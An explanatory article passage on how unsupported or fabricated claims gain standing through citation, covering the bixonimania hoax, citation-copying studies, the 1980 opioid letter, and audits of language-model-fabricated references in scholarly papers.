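# How fabricated claims gain legitimacy through academic citation and debate

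## How a claim gains standing without evidence

Researchers seldom repeat the work they build on. They look it up, judge whether it seems sound, and cite it. Science could hardly function otherwise, but this habit means that a claim with no evidence can pass from paper to paper until it looks established, because each new reader takes the earlier papers as a sign that somebody checked it. The claim may have started as fraud, as a joke or, increasingly, as a sentence from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

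### Standing and laundering

The *standing* of a claim is how far a community treats it as settled or worth relying on, whatever the evidence for it. A claim has standing when, for example, a textbook author states it without a qualifier or a doctor prescribes a treatment because of it. Standing is specific to a community, so a claim can have high standing among wellness bloggers and none among dermatologists.

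*Laundering* is the process by which a claim gains standing from the outlets and people that repeat it, without any new evidence. It resembles money laundering, in which cash passes through respectable businesses until nobody can see where it came from. Unlike money launderers, who know what they are doing, everyone involved in laundering a claim may be acting in good faith.

A reader can test for laundering by comparing the claim at two dates. If more people rely on it at the later date, but nobody has added an observation, repeated the experiment or done a new analysis since the earlier one, then the extra standing came from repetition.

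Suppose a researcher invents the data for a trial, reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, and happens to be right. Other authors cite the trial, and a committee writes the drug into its guideline. The claim has been laundered even though it is true, because it gained standing without evidence. This matters in practice because the invented data also include a dose, an effect size and a rate of side effects, and there is no reason to expect any of those to be right. Once a real trial supports the claim, the standing it gains from that trial is earned, even if other papers still cite the fabricated one.

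Honest researchers also publish many false claims. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, using studies that detect a real effect 80% of the time and show a spurious one 5% of the time. It will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of its positive findings will be wrong even though nobody has acted improperly. The share may be higher in real fields. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a project under the headline that half of social science research "doesn't replicate", meaning that repeating the studies did not give the original results. A failed replication weakens the original finding but does not prove it false. Publishing a false positive is not laundering, because the finding has some evidence, though misleading, and a careful reader gives it only the modest standing that one study deserves. Laundering begins if the finding then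 becomes accepted as fact through citation alone.

This definition is broad, because nearly every finding gains a little standing from repetition alone. Laundering is a matter of degree, and the cases worth studying are those where a claim's standing comes to far exceed its evidence, or where there was no evidence to begin with.

A claim that starts as an honest error may later be laundered. Laundering also differs from misinformation that never reaches experts. A rumour about a miracle eye cream can win a million believers without any researcher repeating it. Because the rumour does its harm without the authority of scholarship, better checks on journals would not stop it. Scholars of propaganda use "information laundering" more narrowly, for an operation in which an organiser, often a state, plants a story in an obscure outlet and moves it through intermediaries to hide its source. That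 sense requires intent and concealment, and the one used here requires neither, though a propagandist who used scientific journals as the intermediaries would be laundering in both senses.

### How research reaches its readers

Researchers can post a finished manuscript on a public server as a *preprint* before other specialists have reviewed it. Server staff usually screen submissions only lightly. To publish the manuscript formally, researchers send it to a journal, where an editor asks others in the field to assess it and advise whether to accept it, a process called *peer review*. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript. They seldom see the raw data, and few open every reference.

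Both preprints and journal articles usually carry a *DOI* (digital object identifier), a permanent string of characters that leads to the document even if its web address changes. A DOI does not guarantee the document's quality. *Indexing* a paper means listing it in a searchable database. Some databases, such as Web of Science, include only selected journals, so inclusion is a mild endorsement, while Google Scholar includes nearly anything that has the form of a scholarly paper.

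A *citation* is a pointer in the text to an earlier work, with the details in a reference list at the end. Authors cite work they rely on, work they dispute and work they merely want to acknowledge, and a citation count adds all three together.

*Evidence synthesis* covers systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one conclusion. *Treatments in Periorbital Hyperpigmentation*, a review of remedies for dark skin around the eyes, follows the usual method. The reviewers searched six databases through June 2025, kept 31 studies with a total of 1,257 patients, rated each study's risk of bias and pooled the results. Doctors and guideline committees often read the synthesis instead of the studies, so a fabricated study included in one can influence many people who never read the study itself.

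Editors *retract* an article they no longer trust by marking it as unreliable and publishing a notice that gives the reason. The article normally stays online. Preprint servers have an equivalent called withdrawal. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, maintains a database that held over 64,000 of them in April 2026.

### The five steps

A claim that goes all the way from nothing to general acceptance passes through five steps.

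1. **Origin.** A person or a machine produces the claim.
2. **Publication.** The claim appears in something with the form of scholarship, such as a preprint or a journal article, and from then on other people can cite it.
3. **Citation.** Other authors refer to it in work of their own, which is often perfectly sound in every other respect.
4. **Expert engagement.** Named specialists endorse the claim, or argue about it.
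5. **Use.** Members of the public or policymakers act on it.

At each step, someone could check the claim but has a reason not to, because the people at the previous step appear to have already checked it.

A fabricated claim can stop spreading at any stage, even after it passes peer review. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a case report of a healthy man whose heart was in his abdomen. Sleuths suspected that the images came from a satirical 2015 April Fools' paper about "Tin Man Syndrome". The journal retracted the report on 22 August, along with five others that shared authors with it. The journal's stated reason, as quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), was that the authors were "unable to provide the necessary documentation". According to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*, none of the six had any citations in Web of Science.

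### The invented disease bixonimania

An invention that spread more widely came from Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the idea came from her lectures. Few of her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, understood where language models get their information, and she wanted an example that would let them follow a condition from a loose mention to "a full-blown disease" in the models' answers. She made up an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, a university to study it and a researcher to describe it. Her team consulted physicians and patients beforehand about how to keep the experiment from doing harm.

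The name bixonimania first appeared in blog posts on Medium in mid-March 2024. Two preprints followed on Preprints.org, on 26 April and 6 May. The team filled them with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and the suffix "-mania" is a psychiatric term that doesn't belong in the name of a skin condition. The May preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Two of its nine references cannot be genuine, because they cite articles from 2023 with bixonimania in their titles, before anyone had coined the word.

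Press accounts tend to quote a blunter warning, "This entire paper is made up". The researchers who cited the paper did not overlook that line, because it is not in the May preprint they cited. But the preprint's abstract alone contained enough to warn them. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red, and mentions patients with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z". The Fitzpatrick scale, which every dermatologist knows, has six types, numbered I to VI.

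Apart from these absurdities, the text reads like any other clinical paper, with p-values, an ethics statement and a limitations section. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a conceptual paper from 2026, calls this effect "clinical language shielding", in which readers take medical wording as a sign of credibility and do not assess the content. Language models have a similar weakness. The paper also describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models and found that safety filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language.

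Chatbots were describing the disease as real within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*, reports chatbot answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot produced the sentence "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed the condition to excessive blue light. The first preprint was not posted until 26 April, so some of these answers may have relied only on the blog posts.

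How bad this was depends on what people had typed. Some of the answers came from questions about eyelid colour and blue light, but others came from questions that already contained the word bixonimania, and a question with a false premise is a much harder test. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a 2026 audit of five models on orthodontic questions, found clinically serious errors in 60 of 225 answers (26.7%) when the question contained an invented element, and in 5 of 275 (1.8%) when it did not. Part of that gap arises because one of the error types, going along with an invention, can occur only when the question contains one. Osmanovic Thunström's informal checks also suggest that wording matters, though she gives no rate. When she described symptoms without the name, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and arrived at bixonimania only after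 she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned screens.

She attributes the result mainly to training data, in particular Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to build their models. The speed of the result suggests that live web search was at least partly responsible. Developers collect training data well before they release a model, whereas some chatbots look up pages while composing an answer, and a search for a word that exists on only a handful of pages will return those pages.

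So the claim had reached the public, the last of the five steps, before any researcher had cited it. The citation came on 27 November 2024, in the medical journal *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM), at a teaching hospital in Haryana, India. In a passage on screen time, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the May preprint as the source.

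The citation put an invented disease into the peer-reviewed literature, but it is not evidence that specialists had come to believe in it. Banchhor and colleagues sorted their patients into four established types of skin darkening and diagnosed nobody with bixonimania. Their list of skin colours did not include pink, the disease's supposed hallmark. They mention bixonimania only in passing, next to their own finding that patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 for mild cases. That finding depends on their patient data, whether strong or weak, and the false reference adds no support.

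Smithsonian magazine concludes that those who cited the preprints had not read them, and it is hard to think of another explanation. How they found the preprints is less clear. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, states as fact that researchers "relying on AI-generated outputs" spread the claim about the disease. Osmanovic Thunström says only that the general rise in fake references suggests this. The *Cureus* paper does not show whether its authors used a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, so a guess about how the claim spread has itself gained standing through retelling.

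One citation also can't show how often peer review fails. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors cited the preprints and that reviewers stopped them, but there would be no public record of this. A stricter dermatology journal might have caught the sentence. Cureus describes its review as rigorous and in multiple rounds, while Retraction Watch's *Researcher claims his case report was stolen by someone else* refers to *Cureus* as a "troubled" brand. Osmanovic Thunström also says that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real because it now had a peer-reviewed source. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the chatbots had already been naming the disease for seven months by then.

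In March 2026 *Nature* tried ChatGPT again. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the chatbot first described bixonimania as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" and a few days later as real. OpenAI, its developer, replied that the technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". That may well be true on average, but two contradictory answers within days do not support the claim for this disease.

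*Nature* also contacted *Cureus*, which retracted the paper on 30 March over the "presence of three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". *Nature* published its report on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the May preprint by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) for "fabricated and non-authentic content", after 23 months online. Several chatbots have since begun to give correct answers about bixonimania. Because they can now easily find the exposure of the hoax, bixonimania no longer tests whether a model can recognise a fake unaided.

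## When a citation is evidence for a claim

Anyone who read the *Cureus* paper before its retraction would have seen a sentence about bixonimania with a reference attached, and could reasonably have assumed that somebody had studied the disease. Most readers make this inference without noticing, and some authors make it openly. *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles* (Corneille, Havemann and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the misuses of authority, describing writers who argue that a line of research must be important and good because the earlier work has many citations.

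To get from "researchers cite a source for this claim" to "there is evidence for this claim", a reader has to assume that:

1. the researchers who cite the source have read it;
2. the source says what they cite it for;
3. the source had evidence for what it says;
4. the researchers made up their minds independently, so that ten citations tell the reader more than one.

Readers also assume that the source exists, though fabricated references have made this assumption less safe. A citation is good evidence when all these assumptions hold, but any one of them can fail on its own. Researchers can correctly describe a paper they never opened, or carefully read and accurately report one that contains no data.

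### Estimating readers from misprints

Typing errors in reference lists can be used to estimate indirectly how many people read what they cite. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury examined citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which by then had been cited about 4,300 times. The volume, page number or year was wrong in 196 of these citations, but there were only 45 different mistakes, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people seldom mistype a reference in the same way by chance, so most of the repeats must come from people who copied the reference from someone else's paper.

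If 45 citers made the original mistakes, the other 151 copied them, which comes to about 3.4 copies per mistake. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a mistake, so they should copy correct references just as often. For every citer who took the details from the original paper, then, about 3.4 copied them. With D for the number of different misprints and T for the total number, the share of citers who went to the original is

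R = 1 / (1 + (T − D)/D) = D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

People who copy also make new mistakes of their own, and this hides some of the copying. The correction brings in the total number of citations, N, which was 4,301:

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,105/4,256) ≈ 0.22

A further correction, for the time misprints take to build up, lowers the figure to 0.17. This is the origin of the often-repeated claim that only about 20% of citers read the original. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) extended the method to twelve famous papers and got estimates from 11% to 58%. Pooling the papers, assuming the true rate was the same for all of them, gave an estimate of 18%, with a 95% probability that the rate was below 34%.

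Strictly, the method measures where people get their page numbers, so its weakest step is inferring that someone who copied a reference did not read the paper. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a blog post, objects that a researcher may read a paper one day and look up its details elsewhere on another. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. That is persuasive for people who discovered the paper through the faulty reference, but less so for physicists who had known it for years. Simkin and Roychowdhury's definition of a reader can also overcount, since it includes anyone who took the details from a trusted database, whether or not they opened the paper.

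The other problems seem smaller. Authors repeat their own mistakes from one paper to the next, and adjusting for this raises the simple estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the supposedly misprinted references against the articles themselves, they found that 16 were correct and that the citation database had introduced the errors. Some mistakes are also more likely than others, but chance could explain the 78 repeats only if one particular mistake made up about 40% of the total. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003) reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 20% was too low and put the share at 50%.

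Copied wording is stronger evidence of second-hand citation than copied page numbers. In an older study that Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, Hoerman and Nowicke examined a passage from a book by Ortega that Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, six reproduced all three distortions. Those six papers are very unlikely to have taken the words directly from Ortega's book, though seven papers are too few to estimate how common such copying is. *Literature practices* (Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos, 2019) surveyed 112 authors in psychology and education, and a high percentage admitted to shortcuts such as citing a source second-hand or reading only parts of it.

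*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger survey, which asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations and found that 54% of the cited works had had little or no influence on them. They may still have read those works, since one can study a paper closely and take nothing from it. But the survey also found that citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence, and that researchers read papers more superficially when they think them poor. The misprint model implies nearly the opposite, because early citers have few reference lists to copy from. It predicts that about four of the ten people who cite a paper with ten citations have read it, a higher share than for a famous paper. The survey is the more direct evidence, and it suggests that people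 read obscure papers, where fabricated claims often start, with the least care.

### Quotation errors and the 1980 letter on opioids

Other researchers have compared citing sentences with the works they cite. Brewin (2023), in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, summarises two reviews of the medical literature. One found major errors in about 11% of quotations, meaning that the statement did not match the original authors' claims at all. The other found that in about 10%, the source failed to support the statement, was unrelated to it or contradicted it. Corneille and colleagues give a higher figure, around a quarter, for leading general science journals, but it includes every citation that does not *completely* support the statement.

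These error rates may seem low if only a fifth of citers read the source. They are probably low because copying preserves correct descriptions as well as wrong ones. Copying also makes an average error rate a poor guide to any particular claim. If an influential author misdescribes a source, nearly everyone who copies that description will repeat the error.

The best-known example began in January 1980, when Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 people given the drugs. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history. The letter does not cover people who take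 opioids at home for months or years because of chronic pain.

Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of Porter and Jick's letter up to March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters the journal published at about the same time. Of the 608 citing papers, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. At least 322 papers must have done both, so more than half of the citing papers used the letter as reassurance and left out the hospital setting, which limits what the letter can show.

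Porter and Jick did say that addiction was rare among hospital patients, so citing their letter as evidence that addiction is rare is not an error in itself. Leaving out the hospital setting turns their statement into a claim about everyone. Some authors went further, and CBS News quotes one who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Even authors writing about the harm opioids have done still make mistakes about the letter. A 2017 review, *The opioid epidemic*, describes the four patients as having well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", but the letter does not mention any follow-up after discharge. David Juurlink, who led the citation analysis, told CBS News that the hospital databases of 1980 could have missed cases discovered after discharge, among other things.

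Citations rose sharply after the introduction of the opioid OxyContin in 1995, and more than doubled in 1996, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. That is plausible, but they counted citations, not prescriptions, and doctors were hearing the same message from other sources. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk.

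### Beta amyloid in inclusion body myositis

Porter and Jick had data, though on a different question. Citers can also read a source, describe it correctly and still pass on a claim that nobody has data to support.

One example is *pseudoaddiction*, a term from 1989 for patients who appear addicted to opioids but are really seeking relief from undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found that 224 articles had discussed the idea by 2014. Eighteen of these articles developed or questioned it with anecdotes or theory, and none of the 224 tested it empirically.

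*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces how many specialists came to accept a claim on thin evidence. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 articles presented this as likely or as established fact.

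Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical database PubMed for every English-language article that might discuss beta amyloid or its precursor molecules in muscle disease, and found 766. Of these, 242 contained statements about the molecules in inclusion body myositis. He copied out the statements and the 675 citations attached to them, and labelled each citation supportive, neutral or critical. He also sorted the papers by whether they reported original data on the claim, reviewed the disease, described an animal or cell model, or did something else. A colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. He then built a network, complete to October 2007, with papers as points and citations as arrows between them.

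Greenberg identified three kinds of distortion in this network. One is *citation bias*, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Four papers with original data supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in tissue samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. All four supportive papers came from a single laboratory. Two of the neglected papers came from that same laboratory, so other researchers were evidently neglecting papers because of their results, not because of who produced them.

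*Amplification* is the growth of support through citations to papers that have no data on the claim, such as reviews. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of papers linked by their references. Supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, while critical paths numbered 28. The path counts exaggerate the contrast, because an author who cites a review adds a new path for every chain already running through it. They do show how few papers the support depended on, since 95% of all the paths passed through four reviews by one research group.

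*Invention* covers several ways of creating a fact by citation. In one, which Greenberg calls transmutation, a hypothesis becomes a fact as authors retell it. The researchers who first raised the possibility wrote that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later authors cited them for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations Greenberg found for claims about this timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss it. Elsewhere, authors cited conference abstracts as though they were full papers, or cited contrary results as confirmation, which he calls citation diversion.

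To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which everyone who made a supportive statement also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. He then ranked the papers with the kind of algorithm that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. In this simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked as authorities. It doesn't show whether specialists would have changed their minds.

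Greenberg also requested 27 funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency released nine, and eight of them contained citation bias or invention, in some cases as the direct justification for the proposed research. Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the claim was true. He also studied only one claim, so his figures cannot show how common such networks are.

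### Ten readings and ten copies

Greenberg suggests that the belief about beta amyloid may have been an *information cascade*, in which people see an advantage in following the prevailing view rather than their own private information. Many of the authors may never have heard of the contrary data, because no review mentioned it.

Even researchers who know the contrary evidence can leave it out without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop describes how she used to cite three twin studies in her talks, all showing a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two she did not mention a fourth study with very different results, although she had collaborated with its authors and knew the findings well. Such omissions seem to be common. Corneille and colleagues cite an estimate that only 12% of citations to findings that failed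 to replicate acknowledge the failure.

Citation counts also influence later readers. In an experiment within their survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that showing researchers a paper's low citation count lowered their opinion of its quality. A researcher who checks the count before judging a paper is partly repeating the judgement of earlier citers.

Citations are stronger evidence for a claim when the researchers citing the source have read it independently. Suppose ten papers cite a source as support for a claim, and a reader who hasn't seen the source thinks it is as likely to support the claim as not. Suppose also that researchers who read the source cite it as support 80% of the time if it does support the claim, and 20% of the time, by mistake, if it doesn't. Each citation based on an independent reading then multiplies the odds that the source supports the claim by 0.8/0.2 =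 4. A copied citation leaves the odds unchanged, because researchers would copy it whether or not the source supports the claim.

| Citers who read the source, out of ten | Odds that it supports the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If all ten read the source, the matter is practically settled. If one wrote a review and the other nine copied from it, the ten citations provide no more evidence than the review alone, and another hundred copies would add nothing. The rows for two and five readers correspond to Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate of 20% and the physicist's preferred 50%. The reference lists can look identical in all four situations.

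Even the top row is too optimistic if some researchers read the source and decided not to cite it. Suppose 50 people read it and ten cited it as support. Under the same assumptions, we would expect about 40 citations if the source supports the claim and about ten if it doesn't. The ten citations would then be strong evidence that the source doesn't support the claim, but nobody could tell from the literature, because it wouldn't show that another 40 people had read the source and found it unconvincing.

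The calculation also concerns only what the source says. Ten careful readings of a clinical trial add no patients to it, and if the data are convincing fabrications, all ten readers will mistake them for real.

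## References to works that do not exist

The studies of misprints and misquotations assumed that the cited work exists. A *fabricated reference* is a bibliography entry for a work that does not exist. Since nobody can have read the work, every later citation of it is either copied from an earlier one or invented anew.

### Invented works, chimeras and wrong details

In some fabricated references, no part matches a real publication. A paper in the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited an article on "avatar-based interaction in virtual environments" by John Smith and Jane Doe. The cited journal is real, but the volume contains no such article. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) put 66 of 100 fabricated references from that conference in this category.

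A *chimeric reference* is a fabricated reference assembled from parts of real publications. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes one that credits Lin, Chen and Liu with a paper on ContrastiveMix, a method for understanding speech in several languages. A paper on ContrastiveMix did appear at the conference named in the reference, but Do, Lee and Hwang wrote it, and it is about searching for information across languages. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, analyse another chimeric reference, which a chatbot produced during an experiment. The cited article does not exist, but the listed first author studies the subject and has published with both co-authors, the page numbers are plausible for the volume, and the DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs.

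A reference that gets the details of a real work wrong is not fabricated. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 16 conference papers that cite a method called AugMix under the same incorrect title. They traced the probable cause to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button supplied the wrong title. Anyone who searches for AugMix will still find the original paper, and the wrong title does not affect its evidence.

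In practice, the test is whether a reader can identify one work that the author must have meant, and the answer isn't always clear. Early in 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that the *International Dental Journal* had published a paper citing him. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the entry gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One auditor might call this a chimera and another a badly garbled reference to a real work. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, classified 30 references in computing education papers as hallucinated, and 17 of them combined a real title with false authors or other false details, so a check of titles alone would have missed those 17.

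### How they arise

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Unless it has a search tool, it doesn't look anything up. Reference lists are easy to imitate because their format is rigid. If a paper is famous, the model has seen the same entry thousands of times in training and will usually reproduce it correctly. For an obscure paper, it has only learned which surnames, journals and title words tend to occur together in that field, and it combines these into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Details such as DOIs are harder still. The first part of a DOI identifies the publisher, so the model may get it right, but the rest is often close to arbitrary.

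Xu and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. They asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked the 331,809 usable entries. The share of invalid entries ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst. Across all the models, it was 28% for entries dated 2000 and 99% for entries dated 2025. Few, if any, works from 2025 would have been in the models' training data. These rates are little guide to how common invalid references are in published papers, because each prompt required 10, 20 or 30 references, and a model that could produce only six valid ones still had to supply the rest.

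Models also introduce errors into references to real works. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews with 176 references in total. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the real ones contained errors, often in the DOI. An author who asks a chatbot only to format genuine references may get some of them back with reworded titles or altered DOIs.

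People were already citing non-existent works before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Xu and colleagues found that between 0.76% and 0.98% of the papers at eight conferences contained an invalid citation in each year from 2020 to 2024. One security paper from 2022 cites a talk from a 2021 conference, but the conference's complete proceedings do not include it. People make these errors when they merge two papers in memory or copy someone else's incorrect entry. Some may also cite an internal manuscript that outsiders cannot see.

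In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay traces one such *ghost reference* in Google Scholar. Tay explains that a citation index collects papers, extracts their reference lists, matches each entry to a work it already holds and adds up the matches. When Google Scholar can't match an entry, it may create a new record from the entry and label it a citation. The record has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it accumulates citations like any other. Such records are useful for old books that exist only in print, but they also allow invented works into the index.

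Tay's ghost reference had 43 citations. Some were in papers dated 2019 and 2021, so a chatbot probably didn't invent it, although Tay adds that the citing papers were so poor that their dates may be wrong. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the work, it replied that the work existed and pointed to a web page from another journal that had cited it. This is *circular sourcing*, in which a repetition of a claim is treated as confirmation of it. The paid version sometimes recognised that the work was fake because it found a social media post exposing it. According to Tay, the indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create records for unmatched references.

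A fabricated reference can also pass from paper to paper. Ansari found that one of the NeurIPS fabrications had already appeared in the first version of someone else's preprint, whose authors later removed it. Ansari concludes that a language model learned the entry in training and reproduced it. Tay doubts that this happens much, because any one false entry makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. A person could also have copied the entry from the preprint's reference list, or a chatbot could have found the preprint through a web search and copied it from there.

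### How many there are

In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They searched for each title in large databases, discarded entries that did not refer to academic works, then cleaned up the remaining titles and searched again, finally in Google Scholar. Many of the references that still had no match were real works missing from the databases or entries that the software had misread.

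Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references with no match before language models came into wide use and treated any later increase as fabrication, rather than classifying individual references. For example, if 1.00% of references had no match in a typical month of 2021 and 1.39% had none in August 2025, the estimated fabrication rate for August 2025 would be 0.39%. Their actual estimates for that month were 0.39% for arXiv, 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central and 1.91% for SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The rise was steepest from mid-2024. Assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they had sampled one paper in ten and scaled up.

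Subtracting a baseline removes errors that stay constant over time, but it can't separate fabrication from other changes after 2022, such as authors citing more works that the databases had not yet added. Still, rates were higher in the fields and papers with more signs of machine-written text, as one would expect if chatbots were the main cause.

The method is also most likely to miss the fabricated references that have spread furthest, which matters a good deal for laundering. Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited it, so Tay's ghost reference, with its 43 citations, would probably have passed. In a separate analysis, however, they found a growing number of entries that match no publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists.

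They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the suspect references remained. This figure may overstate the share of fabrications that survive peer review, because some of the unmatched references must be real works that the databases lack, and reviewers would have had no reason to remove those.

A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, the team could verify 97.1 million references and identified more than 4,000 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the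 affected papers. The team used AI to tell fabricated references from badly formatted ones. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, objected that the team had published too little about how it designed and tested the AI.

The two audits give very different rates for largely the same literature. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 fabricated references per 100 papers. Topaz's figures for 2025 imply about 0.3 per 100 papers, roughly forty times fewer. Both audits' methods probably contribute to the gap. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that Topaz's team had left out references without a working identifier, nearly a quarter of the total, and fabrications are especially likely to lack one. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may include real works with reworded titles.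 The steep rise that both audits found is much more reliable than either total.

Smaller audits, in which people inspected the suspicious entries, fall between the two. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers through their software, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants checked these by hand over about a month and confirmed 739 as invalid, including 603 that nobody could trace and 136 with serious errors. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found the 100 fabrications that Ansari later classified. *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, and Naddaf and Quill report that 65 of the 100 most suspicious contained a reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the same share of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 had this problem (65 out of every 4,000 or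 so), more than 110,000 would be affected. Since *Nature* checked only the top 100 by hand, the true number may be higher.

| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.4% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% (including serious errors) |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | at least 1.6% |
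| Denny and colleagues | A computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |
| İlter | 50 surveys of language model research, 2025–26 | 8% (four papers) |

The last figure is less alarming than it looks because these surveys average 186 references each, which gives them many more chances for a mistake than an ordinary paper has.

### İlter's re-audit

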